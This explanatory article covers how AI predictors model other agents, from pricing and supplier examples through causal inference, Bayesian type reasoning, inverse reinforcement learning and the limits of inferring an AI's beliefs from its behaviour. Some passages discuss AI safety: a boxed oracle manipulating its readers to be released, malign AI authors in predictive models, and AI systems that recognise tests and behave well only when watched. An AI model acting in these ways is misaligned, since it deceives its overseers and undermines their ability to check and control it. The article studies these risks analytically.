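# How AI predictors model other agents, and what this means for their safety

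## What changes when a forecast includes other agents

A predictor is a system that estimates how likely outcomes are, rather than trying to bring them about. Some predictors forecast natural events, such as tomorrow's rainfall. Others forecast elections, markets or the future of a research field, which depend on people, firms and other AI systems with goals of their own. Predicting such agents usually involves opponent modelling, which means building a model of another agent's goals, beliefs or policy (its rule for choosing actions) to predict what it will do. The other agent need not be hostile; the term comes from early work on competitive games such as chess, as Albrecht and Stone explain in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2018).

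### A price rise and a rival

A hypothetical firm sells a product for €10 and asks an AI what would happen if it charged €12. The firm has one rival, which also charges €10. Each has 100 customers and spends €6 to make a unit. Changing supplier is a nuisance, so none of the firm's customers will switch to save €2 or less, but 60 will switch to save €3. Every quarter the rival either holds its price at €10 or cuts it to €9. In the past forty quarters it cut four times, each time to clear old stock.

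A predictor that only counts past cases will put the chance of the rival cutting its price at 10%. If the rival holds its price, the firm keeps all its customers at the new price and earns €600 a quarter. If the rival cuts, the firm keeps 40 customers and earns €240. The firm's expected earnings are therefore €564 a quarter, compared with €400 today, so the price rise looks like a good idea.

The rival's own profits tell a different story:

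| Firm's price | Rival holds at €10 | Rival cuts to €9 |
|---|---|---|
| €10 | 100 × €4 = €400 | 100 × €3 = €300 |
| €12 | 100 × €4 = €400 | 160 × €3 = €480 |

At the old price a cut won the rival no customers and cost it €100, so it cut only when it had stock to get rid of. At the new price a cut wins 60 customers. A rival that wants profit will cut, and the firm will end up with €240. The 10% was a perfectly accurate count, but of choices the rival made while facing a price of €10. Facing €12, it chooses afresh. (With other numbers the rival might do best by raising its own price too. The old count couldn't have revealed that either.)

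Counting past moves is an established way to predict another agent. In "fictitious play", which dates from 1951, each player in a game models the other by the frequencies of the other's past moves. Albrecht and Stone point out that early methods assumed fixed behaviour because tracking changes made the problem harder. In the pricing case, the rival's wish for profit stayed fixed while the effect of a cut changed. A predictor that knew of that wish could work out the cut from the table. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The rival meets this definition, unlike a vending machine with a fixed price.

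### Lucas's critique of economic forecasting

Economists had this argument in the 1970s. Governments were using large statistical models to compare policies, and Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that the models were unfit for the purpose however well they forecast. He wrote them in the general form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, e_t)$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ the outside influences on it, including whatever the government sets, $e$ random shocks, and $\theta$ a list of numbers that economists estimate from past data. To evaluate a policy, an economist changed $x$ and left $\theta$ alone. But $\theta$ summarises how households and firms make decisions, and they decide partly by what they expect the government to do. So $\theta$ itself depends on the policy. Lucas wrote it as $\theta(\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ describes the rule the government follows,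 and concluded that a change of rule will systematically change the numbers in the model.

The error can be large. One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that invest in equipment. The best forecasts of the time rested on the assumption that firms believed any credit was permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight recessions intends it to be temporary, and a firm that expects the credit to end has a reason to buy equipment now. Lucas calculated that if the credit comes often and never lasts, switching it on has about seven times the effect that the standard method implies. For a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one, he got about 4.5 times. He thought a better treatment of delays would probably lower that figure somewhat.

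Lucas accepted that the models were good at short-term forecasting. He attributed this to forecasters repeatedly adjusting their equations to fit recent errors, which let them follow slow changes in behaviour without understanding the cause. He concluded that success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can compare policies. Similarly, an AI system might have an excellent record of predicting whether the rival will cut its price next quarter, but if the firm's own price stayed the same throughout, that record is no evidence that the system can predict how the rival would respond to a change.

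How much this matters depends on the size of the change. According to the account of current practice in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026), forecasts based on past responses remain sensible for modest interventions over short horizons, because the public still expects the usual policy. But when Kitagawa and Martinalli worked out the best path for US interest rates from the start of 2006, the method required large surprises for several quarters in a row, and people would presumably stop being surprised. Newer methods instead estimate how people respond to announcements about future policy, and use those responses to predict the effects of a different policy. These methods are robust to Lucas's critique for a large class of linear models, provided that researchers can isolate several distinct kinds of policy shock. A pricing manager faces the same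 trade-off, because a trial at €10.10 probably wouldn't change the rival's behaviour and so would reveal little about what would happen at €12.

Another response is to simulate the people. *LLM Economist* (2025) describes an artificial economy of language-model agents whose incomes and backgrounds are drawn from census statistics. The agents live under different tax schedules and vote on who sets them. The paper presents the voting as a way to mitigate the Lucas critique, since the rules can then evolve along with the economy. Simulated agents can at least change their behavior when the rules change, unlike a model with a fixed $\theta$, but it is much less clear that they choose as real people would. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) used a collection of 1,260 AI policies to test how well language models forecast a policy's fate from evidence dated before the decision.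 Splitting the reasoning among role-played actors gave worse forecasts than giving one model the whole context. The paper also cites earlier findings that networks of simulated agents drift towards consensus where real people keep disagreeing.

### Seeing, doing and looking back

The question "What happens if the price goes up?" could mean any of three things, which Pearl (2018) distinguishes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*.

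It could be a question about how likely $y$ is, given that one has observed $x$, which Pearl writes as $P(y \mid x)$. A bank analyst who sees the firm's price go up might infer that raw materials have become more expensive, in which case the rival's price will probably go up too.

It could be a question about an intervention, $P(y \mid do(x))$, the probability of $y$ if somebody sets $x$. If the firm decides to charge more while material costs stay the same, the analyst's inference fails. Pearl gives the example of doubling a price. He argues that sales data can't be used alone to predict the result, because customers will react to the new price and may not react as they did to earlier rises.

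The question could also be counterfactual. $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ is the probability that $y$ would have happened under $x$, given that $x'$ and $y'$ actually happened. For example, if the firm raised its price and the rival cut its own, would the rival have done so even if the firm hadn't raised its price?

All three answers depend on the predictor's world model, its internal account of how the world produces what it observes. A predictor is usually unsure which account is right, and so spreads its belief over several. The probability it gives a hypothesis before seeing some evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

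$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

In words, a hypothesis gains belief to the extent that it made the evidence more likely than the alternatives did.

Two hypotheses, equally likely at first, could explain the rival's past price cuts. Under "habit", it cuts in 10% of quarters whatever the firm charges. Under "profit", it makes the calculation in the table, but also cuts occasionally to clear stock. Both predict a cut in 10% of quarters at the old price, so forty quarters of data leave them equally likely. The chance of a cut after the price rise is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 100% = 55%, and the firm can expect €402, about what it earns now. Forty more quarters at €10 wouldn't help the firm tell the hypotheses apart, but a single quarter at €12 would. If the rival cuts in that quarter, the probability of "profit" rises from 1/2 to 10/11. The counterfactual chance that the rival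 would have cut even at €10 is then 1/11 (it acts from habit) plus 10/11 × 1/10 (it wants profit but had stock to clear), or about 18%.

So the answer the firm needed came almost entirely from the prior. Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that this problem is general. For almost all causal models of a standard kind, observational data don't fully determine the answers to interventional and counterfactual questions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) builds on this result. More observational data don't solve the problem. The firm needs an experiment or an assumption about how the rival decides.

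*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves a result in the other direction. It considers an agent that chooses optimally under every mixture of local changes to its environment. For almost all decision problems that meet the paper's assumptions, one could reconstruct from the agent's choices the causal structure and probabilities of everything that causally affects its payoff. By the same reasoning, an AI that could advise the firm perfectly across all such changes would have to contain something equivalent to a causal model of the rival. The theorem describes an ideal agent, since it assumes optimal choices, but it suggests that an AI that gives very good advice about interventions would also have detailed models of other agents.

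When other agents are involved, even a clearly interventional question can be incomplete, because it may not specify whether the rival learns of the new price before picking its own. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) calls an intervention "pre-policy" if it happens before the agents settle their policies, so that they can adapt, and "post-policy" if it happens after. If the rival has already printed its catalogue for the quarter, the firm's price rise is post-policy, and the old 10% is the right number until the next catalogue. Real cases are often mixed, with some agents informed and others not, and *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory so that each agent can respond to whichever changes it sees. There may also be several stable ways for the agents to respond to one another. The mathematics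 then supports claims such as "in every equilibrium, the firm's profit falls", but it needn't single out one forecast.

### Why restrict an AI to prediction?

An oracle is an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined this design as a way to use an AI much more intelligent than people without letting it act on its own. They judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

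A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, sets out the reasons for preferring an oracle. Physical confinement takes away many routes to power, such as control of a factory. A safe oracle is also easier to specify. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to have different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. Confinement also allows further precautions, such as resetting the oracle after each answer, checking a random sample of its answers, or putting the same question to several oracles that can't communicate.

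The answers are the weak point, because a capable oracle with goals of its own could use them to manipulate its readers. As evidence, the paper cites informal experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing him. He succeeded in three of five attempts, although the gatekeepers stood to earn ten dollars by refusing. Five role-plays are limited evidence about superintelligence, but they show that a text-only channel isn't necessarily safe. One remedy the paper mentions is to make the oracle indifferent to how its answers affect people. Later designs for counterfactual oracles are based on this idea.

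An oracle might be asked for a plan or an argument, but a predictor only has to give probabilities, and in principle it needs no preference about which outcome occurs. The safety case therefore rests on the predictor's own goals and abilities. It leaves out third parties, the agents in the forecast other than the predictor and the person asking. The rival in the pricing case is one, and it keeps its goals however securely the firm confines its AI. Third parties also weaken the random checks, because people can check a forecast about charging €12 only by charging €12, and accurate forecasts about €10 don't show that the €12 forecast is accurate.

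Such agents make prediction harder in four ways:

- They mislead: a rival that knows a predictor is studying its prices can hold them steady until a cut will do the most damage.
- They predict back: the rival may have a predictor of its own, so that what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other.
- They react to the forecast: if the rival reads that it is about to cut its price, it may decide to do something else.
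- They may be the source of the predicted text: a language model that predicts how a document continues must in effect guess who wrote it, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that the likeliest author can be a malign AI (one whose goals conflict with those of the predictor's users and which would deceive them to reach those goals), even if the training data contain no example of one.

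## Inferring another agent's goals from its behaviour

In the pricing case, the predictor could weigh "habit" against "profit" only because somebody had thought of both explanations. Methods of opponent modelling differ mainly in where such hypotheses come from and in whether they try to infer the agent's next action, its plan or its goal. Albrecht and Stone describe seven families of methods. The table shows the three that matter most for inferring goals, along with reward inference, which their survey treats as a branch of policy reconstruction.

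| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reconstruction | Past actions and the situations in which the agent took them | A probability for each action in each situation |
| Type-based reasoning | A list of types, a prior over them, and past actions | A probability for each type, and so a forecast of the next action |
| Plan recognition | Possible goals, a description of how actions lead to them, and the actions seen so far | The likeliest goals and the plans for reaching them |
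| Reward inference | Past actions, a model of the environment, and an assumption about how the agent chooses | A reward function that would explain the actions |

### Reconstructing a policy

Fictitious play, which counts past moves, is the simplest kind of policy reconstruction. A more detailed method would count moves separately for each circumstance, such as how often a rival company cuts its price when its warehouse is full. But the predictor may not know which circumstances matter. If a choice could depend on the last five observations, each with ten possible values, the predictor would need separate counts for 100,000 different histories, and a rival that moves four times a year will never provide enough data.

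Several methods predict what an agent will do without modelling what it wants. Case-based methods assume that the agent will do roughly what it did in similar situations, which requires a good measure of similarity. Other methods fit a compact model, such as a small machine with a few internal states. One poker program starts by assuming that its opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, which gives it a reasonable forecast from the first hand, and then shifts that assumption towards the moves it sees. Albrecht and Stone point out that leaving out the agent's goals makes such models hard to extend to situations nobody has observed.

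### Updating over types

A type is a complete hypothesis about how another agent chooses its actions. Given the history so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next action. An expert may write the types, or the predictor may have learned them from other agents. If one of the types is right, or nearly right, a few observations can be enough to identify it, whereas learning a policy from scratch may take many.

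Suppose a buyer is thinking of placing a large order with a supplier that has so far handled only small ones. The buyer considers two types. An honest supplier delivers a small order with probability 0.95 and defaults on a large one with probability 0.05. An opportunist delivers a small order with probability 0.90 and defaults on a large one with probability 0.90. The buyer's prior is 0.8 for honest and 0.2 for opportunist, so at the outset the forecast default rate on a large order is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22%. The supplier then delivers ten small orders in a row:

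$$P(\text{honest} \mid \text{10 deliveries}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.95^{10}}{0.8 \times 0.95^{10} + 0.2 \times 0.90^{10}} = \frac{0.479}{0.479 + 0.070} \approx 0.87$$

The forecast default rate is now 0.87 × 5% + 0.13 × 90%, or about 16%.

Ten perfect deliveries have lowered the forecast by only six percentage points, because both types usually deliver small orders. Each delivery multiplies the odds of "honest" by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so it would take sixty in a row to bring the probability of "opportunist" below 1%. Delivery of a single large order would multiply the odds by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, as much as about 42 small ones would, but the buyer can only get that evidence by placing the order they are nervous about.

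Some methods calculate the value of such a test before running it. Albrecht and Stone warn that a test can also change how the other agent behaves. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a robot deliberately influences a person's behaviour, steering the interaction towards the decisions that reveal most about the person's goal. A medium-sized order might let the buyer distinguish the two types at less risk, if they would treat it differently.

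### When the true type is not on the list

Now suppose the supplier is a third type, honest but overstretched. It delivers 95% of small orders but lacks the staff for large ones and would default on 60% of them. Its record on small orders looks just like an honest supplier's. After 200 small orders, of which it delivers 190, the buyer's posterior for "honest" is 99% and its forecast default rate on large orders is about 6%. The forecast started at 22%, so the 200 observations have moved it further from the true rate of 60%.

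Nothing in Bayes' rule signals the problem, since the probabilities of the listed types add up to one whatever happens. Take another supplier, which delivers only 70 small orders out of 100. The buyer ends up about six million to one in favour of "opportunist", even though an opportunist would do that badly only about once in forty million such runs. A separate statistical test of whether the leading type fits the data would catch this supplier. It wouldn't catch the overstretched one, whose small orders fit "honest" perfectly. (Nor would it catch a supplier that behaved well on small orders in order to win a large one.)

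The prior limits how much adding "overstretched" to the list helps. If the buyer assigns prior probabilities of 0.75 to "honest", 0.20 to "opportunist" and 0.05 to "overstretched", small orders will never change the 15 to 1 ratio between "honest" and "overstretched". The forecast then levels off at about 8%.

Two results are more reassuring, though neither helps the buyer much. Albrecht and Stone cite a 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer, under which forecasts of future play come arbitrarily close to the truth if the predictor's prior gives some probability to everything that could really happen. They also report an experiment in a simple pursuit game, where a type-based agent did well without the true types on its list, as long as the list contained similar ones. But the theorem concerns the play that actually takes place, which so far consists of small orders, and two types can behave alike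 on small orders and very differently on large ones.

### Recognising plans

Plan recognition means inferring an agent's goal from a series of its actions. If a rival leases a warehouse and starts hiring drivers, it may be about to offer home delivery. Early methods searched a library of plans for those that contained the observed steps, but somebody had to write the library, and an agent could do something that wasn't in it. In 2009 Ramírez and Geffner replaced the library with a planning program. For each possible goal, their later probabilistic version compares the most efficient plan overall with the most efficient plan that includes the observed actions. If including those actions makes the plan much less efficient, the method gives that goal a lower probability.

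Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour presumes that the agent plans efficiently. Most methods also assume that the agent doesn't know it is being watched, which is more likely to be true of someone using office software than of a competitor.

Language models can attempt the same task without a planner. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren et al., 2026) compared four of them with a classical method based on landmarks, which are actions that any agent pursuing a given goal must take. The classical method favours the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already observed. Given every action, it found the true goal in 99% of problems. The small open model GPT-OSS-20B did so in 97%, GPT-5.4 in 79% and the older GPT-4o in 45%.

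GPT-4o scored 44% when it saw only a tenth of the actions, and seeing the rest barely improved its score. It seems to have guessed from general knowledge which goals were likely and then stuck to the guess. The prompt asked for scores before any explanation, which may have hurt a model that doesn't reason before it answers. With a tenth of the actions, GPT-OSS scored 67%, well above the classical method's 45%, but the scoring was generous. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for first place, and GPT-OSS named about five goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the classical method.

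### Inferring a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent values it. This is useful because goals often stay the same when circumstances change, as the rival's wish for profit did when the firm raised its price. The method needs a behavioural model, which is a rule that connects rewards to actions, such as "the agent always takes the best action" or "it takes better actions more often". It then looks for a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under this rule.

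*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses one difficulty, which is that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. For example, a supplier may deliver small orders because it values its reputation, or because it earns a good margin on each one. Both motives explain its record, but they could lead to different choices on a large order it had already been paid for.

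Another difficulty is that the behavioural model is always somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate work out exactly how far an agent may depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward becomes misleading. In a game such as checkers, a wrong assumption about how far ahead a player looks can lead to a wrong conclusion about what the player values. A player who gives up a piece may not care about it, or may not have seen the capture coming. Albrecht and Stone describe a 1990s program for such games that modelled both how an opponent valued positions and how many moves ahead it looked, and fitted a separate set of values for each depth.

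*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) represents the reward function as readable code. A language model proposes candidate programs and an evolutionary search improves them until they explain an expert's behaviour. People can inspect the result and might spot a program that rewards something absurd. But writing the reward function as code does not reduce the number of other reward functions that fit the data equally well.

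### Hypotheses written by language models

The largest recent change is that several systems since 2025 use a language model to propose the types, goals or relevant mental states for each new domain, and Bayesian inference to weigh its proposals. In earlier systems, a person usually had to specify them.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, apply this to questions about what a person believes or wants. A language model reads a description of the person's behaviour, chooses which mental variables to include, and suggests a few possible values for each. It also estimates the separate probabilities, such as how likely somebody with a certain belief and goal would be to open the fridge. The system combines these by Bayes' rule. If the answer is still too uncertain, it considers adding another mental variable or looking further back in time. It scores each candidate model $M$ of the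 person by

$$U(M,q) = -H\big(P(q \mid X)\big) - \alpha\,|M|$$

where $q$ is the question, $X$ the observations, $H$ entropy (a measure of uncertainty), $|M|$ the number of mental variables and $\alpha$ the penalty for each. The system did very well on several benchmarks. But the score rewards confidence, and a confident answer drawn from a bad list gets the same credit as one drawn from a good list. The buyer who was 99% sure of "honest" would have scored well.

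*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models an agent's behaviour as a program, without representing goals or beliefs. Its system, ROTE, uses a language model to write short Python programs that would reproduce what the agent has done so far. Each program predicts one action at every step. ROTE gives that action probability $1-\epsilon$ and divides the remaining $\epsilon$ among the other actions, so that one surprising move doesn't eliminate a program. It then updates the probability of each program, treating the programs as types, and combines the predictions of the most likely ones.

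In a grid world where people acted out ten routines, ROTE predicted their next moves about as well as other people did. Given twenty steps of a scripted agent's behaviour in one environment, it predicted the agent's next ten steps in another less accurately than in the original environment, but better than the systems Jha and colleagues compared it with. People were still much better at anticipating some purposeful behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Many of the test agents followed fixed routines, which suits a method that looks for routines, and none had a reason to respond to the predictor.

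The approach can produce many hypotheses. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports 8,246 programs that account for people's mistakes on abstract grid puzzles, each a rule that somebody may have been following. A longer list is less likely to omit the true type, but it also leaves more candidates that fit all the behaviour observed so far.

Skill at forecasting doesn't guarantee skill at this kind of inference. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tests language models on simulated worlds with many agents. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities but did worse than chance at inferring agents' traits. Most models predicted the direction of an intervention's effect better than chance, but nearly all predicted its size less accurately than if they had assumed no effect.

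### What behaviour cannot reveal

Better models may well improve on those scores. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* what would remain unpredictable even with perfect inference and unlimited data. They treat an AI as having an internal causal model of the world and choosing whichever decision is best according to that model. An observer sees the AI's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility $Y$, which lies between 0 and 1.

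They also make an assumption that helps the observer a good deal, which they call grounding. In the environment where the AI was trained, its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct:

$$\hat{P}_d(V) = P_d(V) \quad \text{for every decision } d$$

$V$ is the set of all variables, $P_d$ is what really happens after decision $d$, and $\hat{P}_d$ is what the AI believes will happen. The observer can infer the AI's beliefs about the environment from the data. After something changes, the AI is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision without knowing which of the internal models that fit the data the AI has. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

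Theorem 1 covers a change that fixes some variables $Z$ at a value $z$. For each decision $d$, let $p_d$ be the share of training cases in which context $c$ occurred and $Z$ already had the value $z$, let $u_d$ be the average utility in those cases, and let $q_d$ be the share of cases in which $Z$ had some other value. In context $c$, the observer can rule out decision $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

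$$\frac{u_d\,p_d}{p_d+q_d} > \frac{u_{d^*}\,p_{d^*}+q_{d^*}}{p_{d^*}+q_{d^*}}$$

The left side is the worst that $d$ could do after the change, and the right side is the best that $d^*$ could do. The observer knows the results of the cases counted in $p$. In the cases counted in $q$, the AI might believe anything about what fixing $Z$ would do, so the formula counts them all as failures for $d$ and successes for $d^*$. If $d$ still does better, the AI will certainly avoid $d^*$. If no $d$ does better, then by the theorem there are two internal models that fit all the data, and $d^*$ is a good choice under only one of them.

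Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Patients are of five equally common kinds, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart directly. Blood pressure is either 0 or 1. The AI is then asked to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. Each pair in the table gives the results of treatments 0 and 1, in that order, with 1 meaning a good outcome.

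| Patient | Usual blood pressure | Results in training | Pressure fixed at 1, model A | Pressure fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Success rate | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

Models A and B both reproduce the training results exactly. They agree about patients 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was 1 anyway, and differ about the other three. An AI with model A will choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an AI with model B will choose treatment 0. Watching the AI in its original setting could never show which model it has. Across all the models that fit the training results, the AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage could range from −0.4 to +0.8.

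The result depends heavily on how familiar the new situation is. Suppose instead that 90% of patients had blood pressure 1 during training, and that among them treatment 1 worked for 90% and treatment 0 for 50%. After the change, treatment 1 succeeds in at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and treatment 0 in at most 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 55%, so the observer can be sure of the AI's choice. By contrast, if the supplier had received almost no large orders before, the left side of the inequality is close to 0 and the right side close to 1, so the buyer can't rule anything out.

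Observing the AI in several environments narrows the range of decisions it might make in a new one. But Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour cannot rule out any decision if the observer knows only what will change in the new environment, and not how. For example, the observer might know only that blood pressure will somehow work differently at the next hospital.

Some of an AI's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour even when its environment stays the same. One is whether it considers its own decisions fair, meaning that a person would have fared equally well in a different group. If the average utility for the people concerned is 0.7, the AI could believe that group membership makes a difference of anything from −0.7 to +0.3. Whatever the average, the interval includes zero, so behaviour can never prove that the AI considers a decision unfair. The interval also always has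 width 1, which is too wide to show that the AI considers the decision even approximately fair.

Perceived harm is a little easier to infer. It is the amount by which the AI thinks people would have been better off under some default decision. In the medical example, the overall success rates are compatible with treatment 1 harming nobody and with it harming 40% of patients who would have done well on treatment 0. (The general formula printed in the paper appears to contain a slip. For two treatments that each work 90% of the time, it would put the harm of choosing one over the other at 80% or more, when at most 10% of patients could be worse off.)

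Real systems won't meet these assumptions exactly. If the medical AI's beliefs are slightly inaccurate, the lower limit on its preference for treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If it pursues a goal of its own that is met at least 90% of the time when the recorded goal is met, the limit is −0.64. If the observer has no idea how the AI's real goal relates to the recorded one, the limit is −1, and the observer can infer nothing from the AI's behaviour about what it will do in the new environment.

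### Ways to learn more

These limits apply to what an observer can know for certain. An observer who puts a prior on the AI's possible internal models can still make a forecast, as the buyer did, and real systems may be more regular than the worst case.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found a good deal of regularity in language models' answers. They gave the models 500 cases in each of three areas (kidney disease screening, the deception game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments) and asked sixteen questions about each case. Some questions asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision, and described the same trade-off as a probability threshold, as a bet or in terms of how bad different errors would be. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

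For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They stayed accurate for kinds of decision and subject areas that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting their method. Asking a strong model only for its probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers. Weaker models were much less consistent, and often needed more confidence to act when the question was framed as a bet.

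This doesn't contradict Bellot and colleagues, because Smolin and Wilder changed the question and kept the case the same, whereas the medical example changes how the world works. Smolin and Wilder also found that a belief may be specific to a single run of a model. When two models reasoned about a case several times, about half of the variation in the probabilities for that case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to follow.

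An observer who can set the agent tasks learns more than one who only watches. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of at most $n$ steps, and whose chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. They offer it choices between pairs of goals. Each choice shows which goal the agent is more likely to achieve, and enough of them reveal the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

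$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P = 0.5$ and the agent always does as well as possible, goals of 51 steps determine the probability to within 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover the probabilities from the policy of an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. The agent's competence must also be confirmed independently. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that one can otherwise construct a false world model under which an incompetent agent's choices look sensible. A firm could test its own AI on thousands of such choices, but it has no way to test its rival's AI like this.

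## Agents that mislead whoever is modelling them

The buyer in the supplier example assumed that an opportunist would deliver 90% of small orders, compared with an honest supplier's 95%. But an opportunist that knows the buyer is keeping a record can take more care and also deliver 95%. Each delivery then multiplies the odds of "honest" by 0.95/0.95 = 1, so however many deliveries the buyer records, the probability of "honest" stays at 0.8 and the forecast default rate on a large order stays at 22%. In general, observed behaviour is evidence about an agent's type only if the types would behave differently in the situation being observed.

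A buyer who doesn't suspect imitation does worse than one who ignores the record. If this buyer still assumes that opportunists deliver 90% of small orders, the forecast risk keeps falling and reaches 6% after sixty deliveries, while the real risk remains 22%. If a more careful buyer assumes that half of all opportunists imitate honest suppliers, the forecast levels off at about 14%, because a long record rules out only the opportunists that don't imitate.

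### What makes imitation costly

Imitation usually costs something. Suppose an opportunist has to spend €300 more per small order than an honest supplier to match its delivery rate, and expects to gain €40,000 by defaulting on a large order. Imitating the honest supplier for ten small orders costs €3,000, far less than the expected gain. If the buyer won't place a large order until the supplier has handled 134 small ones, imitation costs €40,200, which is more than the expected gain. The opportunist would then do better not to imitate, and the buyer would begin to see its lower delivery rate.

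Economists call this signalling, and usually trace the idea to Michael Spence's 1973 paper on job markets, which Autor (2016) discusses in an MIT lecture. In a model from the textbook chapter *Signalling*, a worker of ability $a$ produces output worth $a$, and getting an education costs the worker $8/a$. Suppose some workers have ability 2 and others 5. Employers can't see ability, so they pay 5 to anyone with an education and 2 to anyone without. Workers of ability 5 get an education because it leaves them with 5 − 1.6 = 3.4 instead of 2. Workers of ability 2 don't, because it would leave them with only 5 − 4 = 1. Education therefore reveals ability, even though it doesn't raise output in this model. If education cost everybody 1.6, the less able workers would get it too, and employers couldn't use it to tell the two groups apart.

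The signal also has to be worth sending for honest agents. *Hidden Characteristics III*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Michigan, works out the range of costs that deter imitators but still leave the signal worth sending. A buyer who asked for a thousand small orders would deter opportunists, but honest suppliers might look for another customer. A large order is a much better test, because an opportunist that delivers it gives up the €40,000, unless it is hoping for an even larger order later.

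Imitation takes the least effort for an agent that knows when it is being watched, because it can stop when nobody is watching. Some AI systems can recognise tests, so their good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in deployment.

### Teaching a false pattern

An opponent can also teach a predictor a false pattern and then exploit it. In an example game, a player chooses to hold its position, raid or attack, and at the same time the opponent chooses to leave a flank open or guard it. The table shows the player's points, and the opponent loses whatever the player wins.

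| Player's choice | Flank open | Flank guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 |
| Raid | +2 | −1 |
| Attack | +3 | −6 |

If the player thinks the flank will be open with probability $f$, a raid is worth $2f - (1-f) = 3f - 1$ points on average and an attack is worth $3f - 6(1-f) = 9f - 6$. The player should therefore attack if $f$ is above 5/6, raid if it is between 1/3 and 5/6, and otherwise hold.

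Suppose the player holds for ten rounds while it counts the opponent's moves, then plays the best response to the running count, taking the safer option in a tie. The opponent leaves its flank open for those ten rounds, losing no points by doing so, and guards it in every later round. The player attacks twice and loses 12 points, then raids for eighteen rounds and loses another 18. By then the share of open rounds has fallen to 1/3, and the player goes back to holding. It would have lost nothing if it had never used the model.

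Giving more weight to recent observations is one way to follow an agent whose behaviour changes, as Albrecht and Stone note. A player that counts only the last five rounds would lose 9 points to this trick instead of 30. But the opponent could then repeat a smaller version of it forever. While the player is holding, the opponent would leave the flank open for two rounds, which is enough to make the player raid for the next four, and then guard the flank during those four rounds.

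Misleading behaviour can also bring an advantage without any sudden betrayal. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2022) analyses two firms that let learning programs decide how much to produce. Each program adjusts output towards whatever would have earned its owner more in the past. In one example, the market price is 1 minus total output, and each firm's unit cost is 1/2. If both firms give their programs their true costs, each earns 1/36. If the first firm instead enters a cost of 3/8, its program produces more, the rival's program responds by producing less, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32 while the rival's falls to 1/64.

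The rival's program has adapted correctly to what the first firm's program does. An observer who inferred the first firm's cost from its output would get 3/8, the number the firm wanted its rival's program to act on. But once both firms use the trick, each earns only 1/50.

### Restricted Nash response

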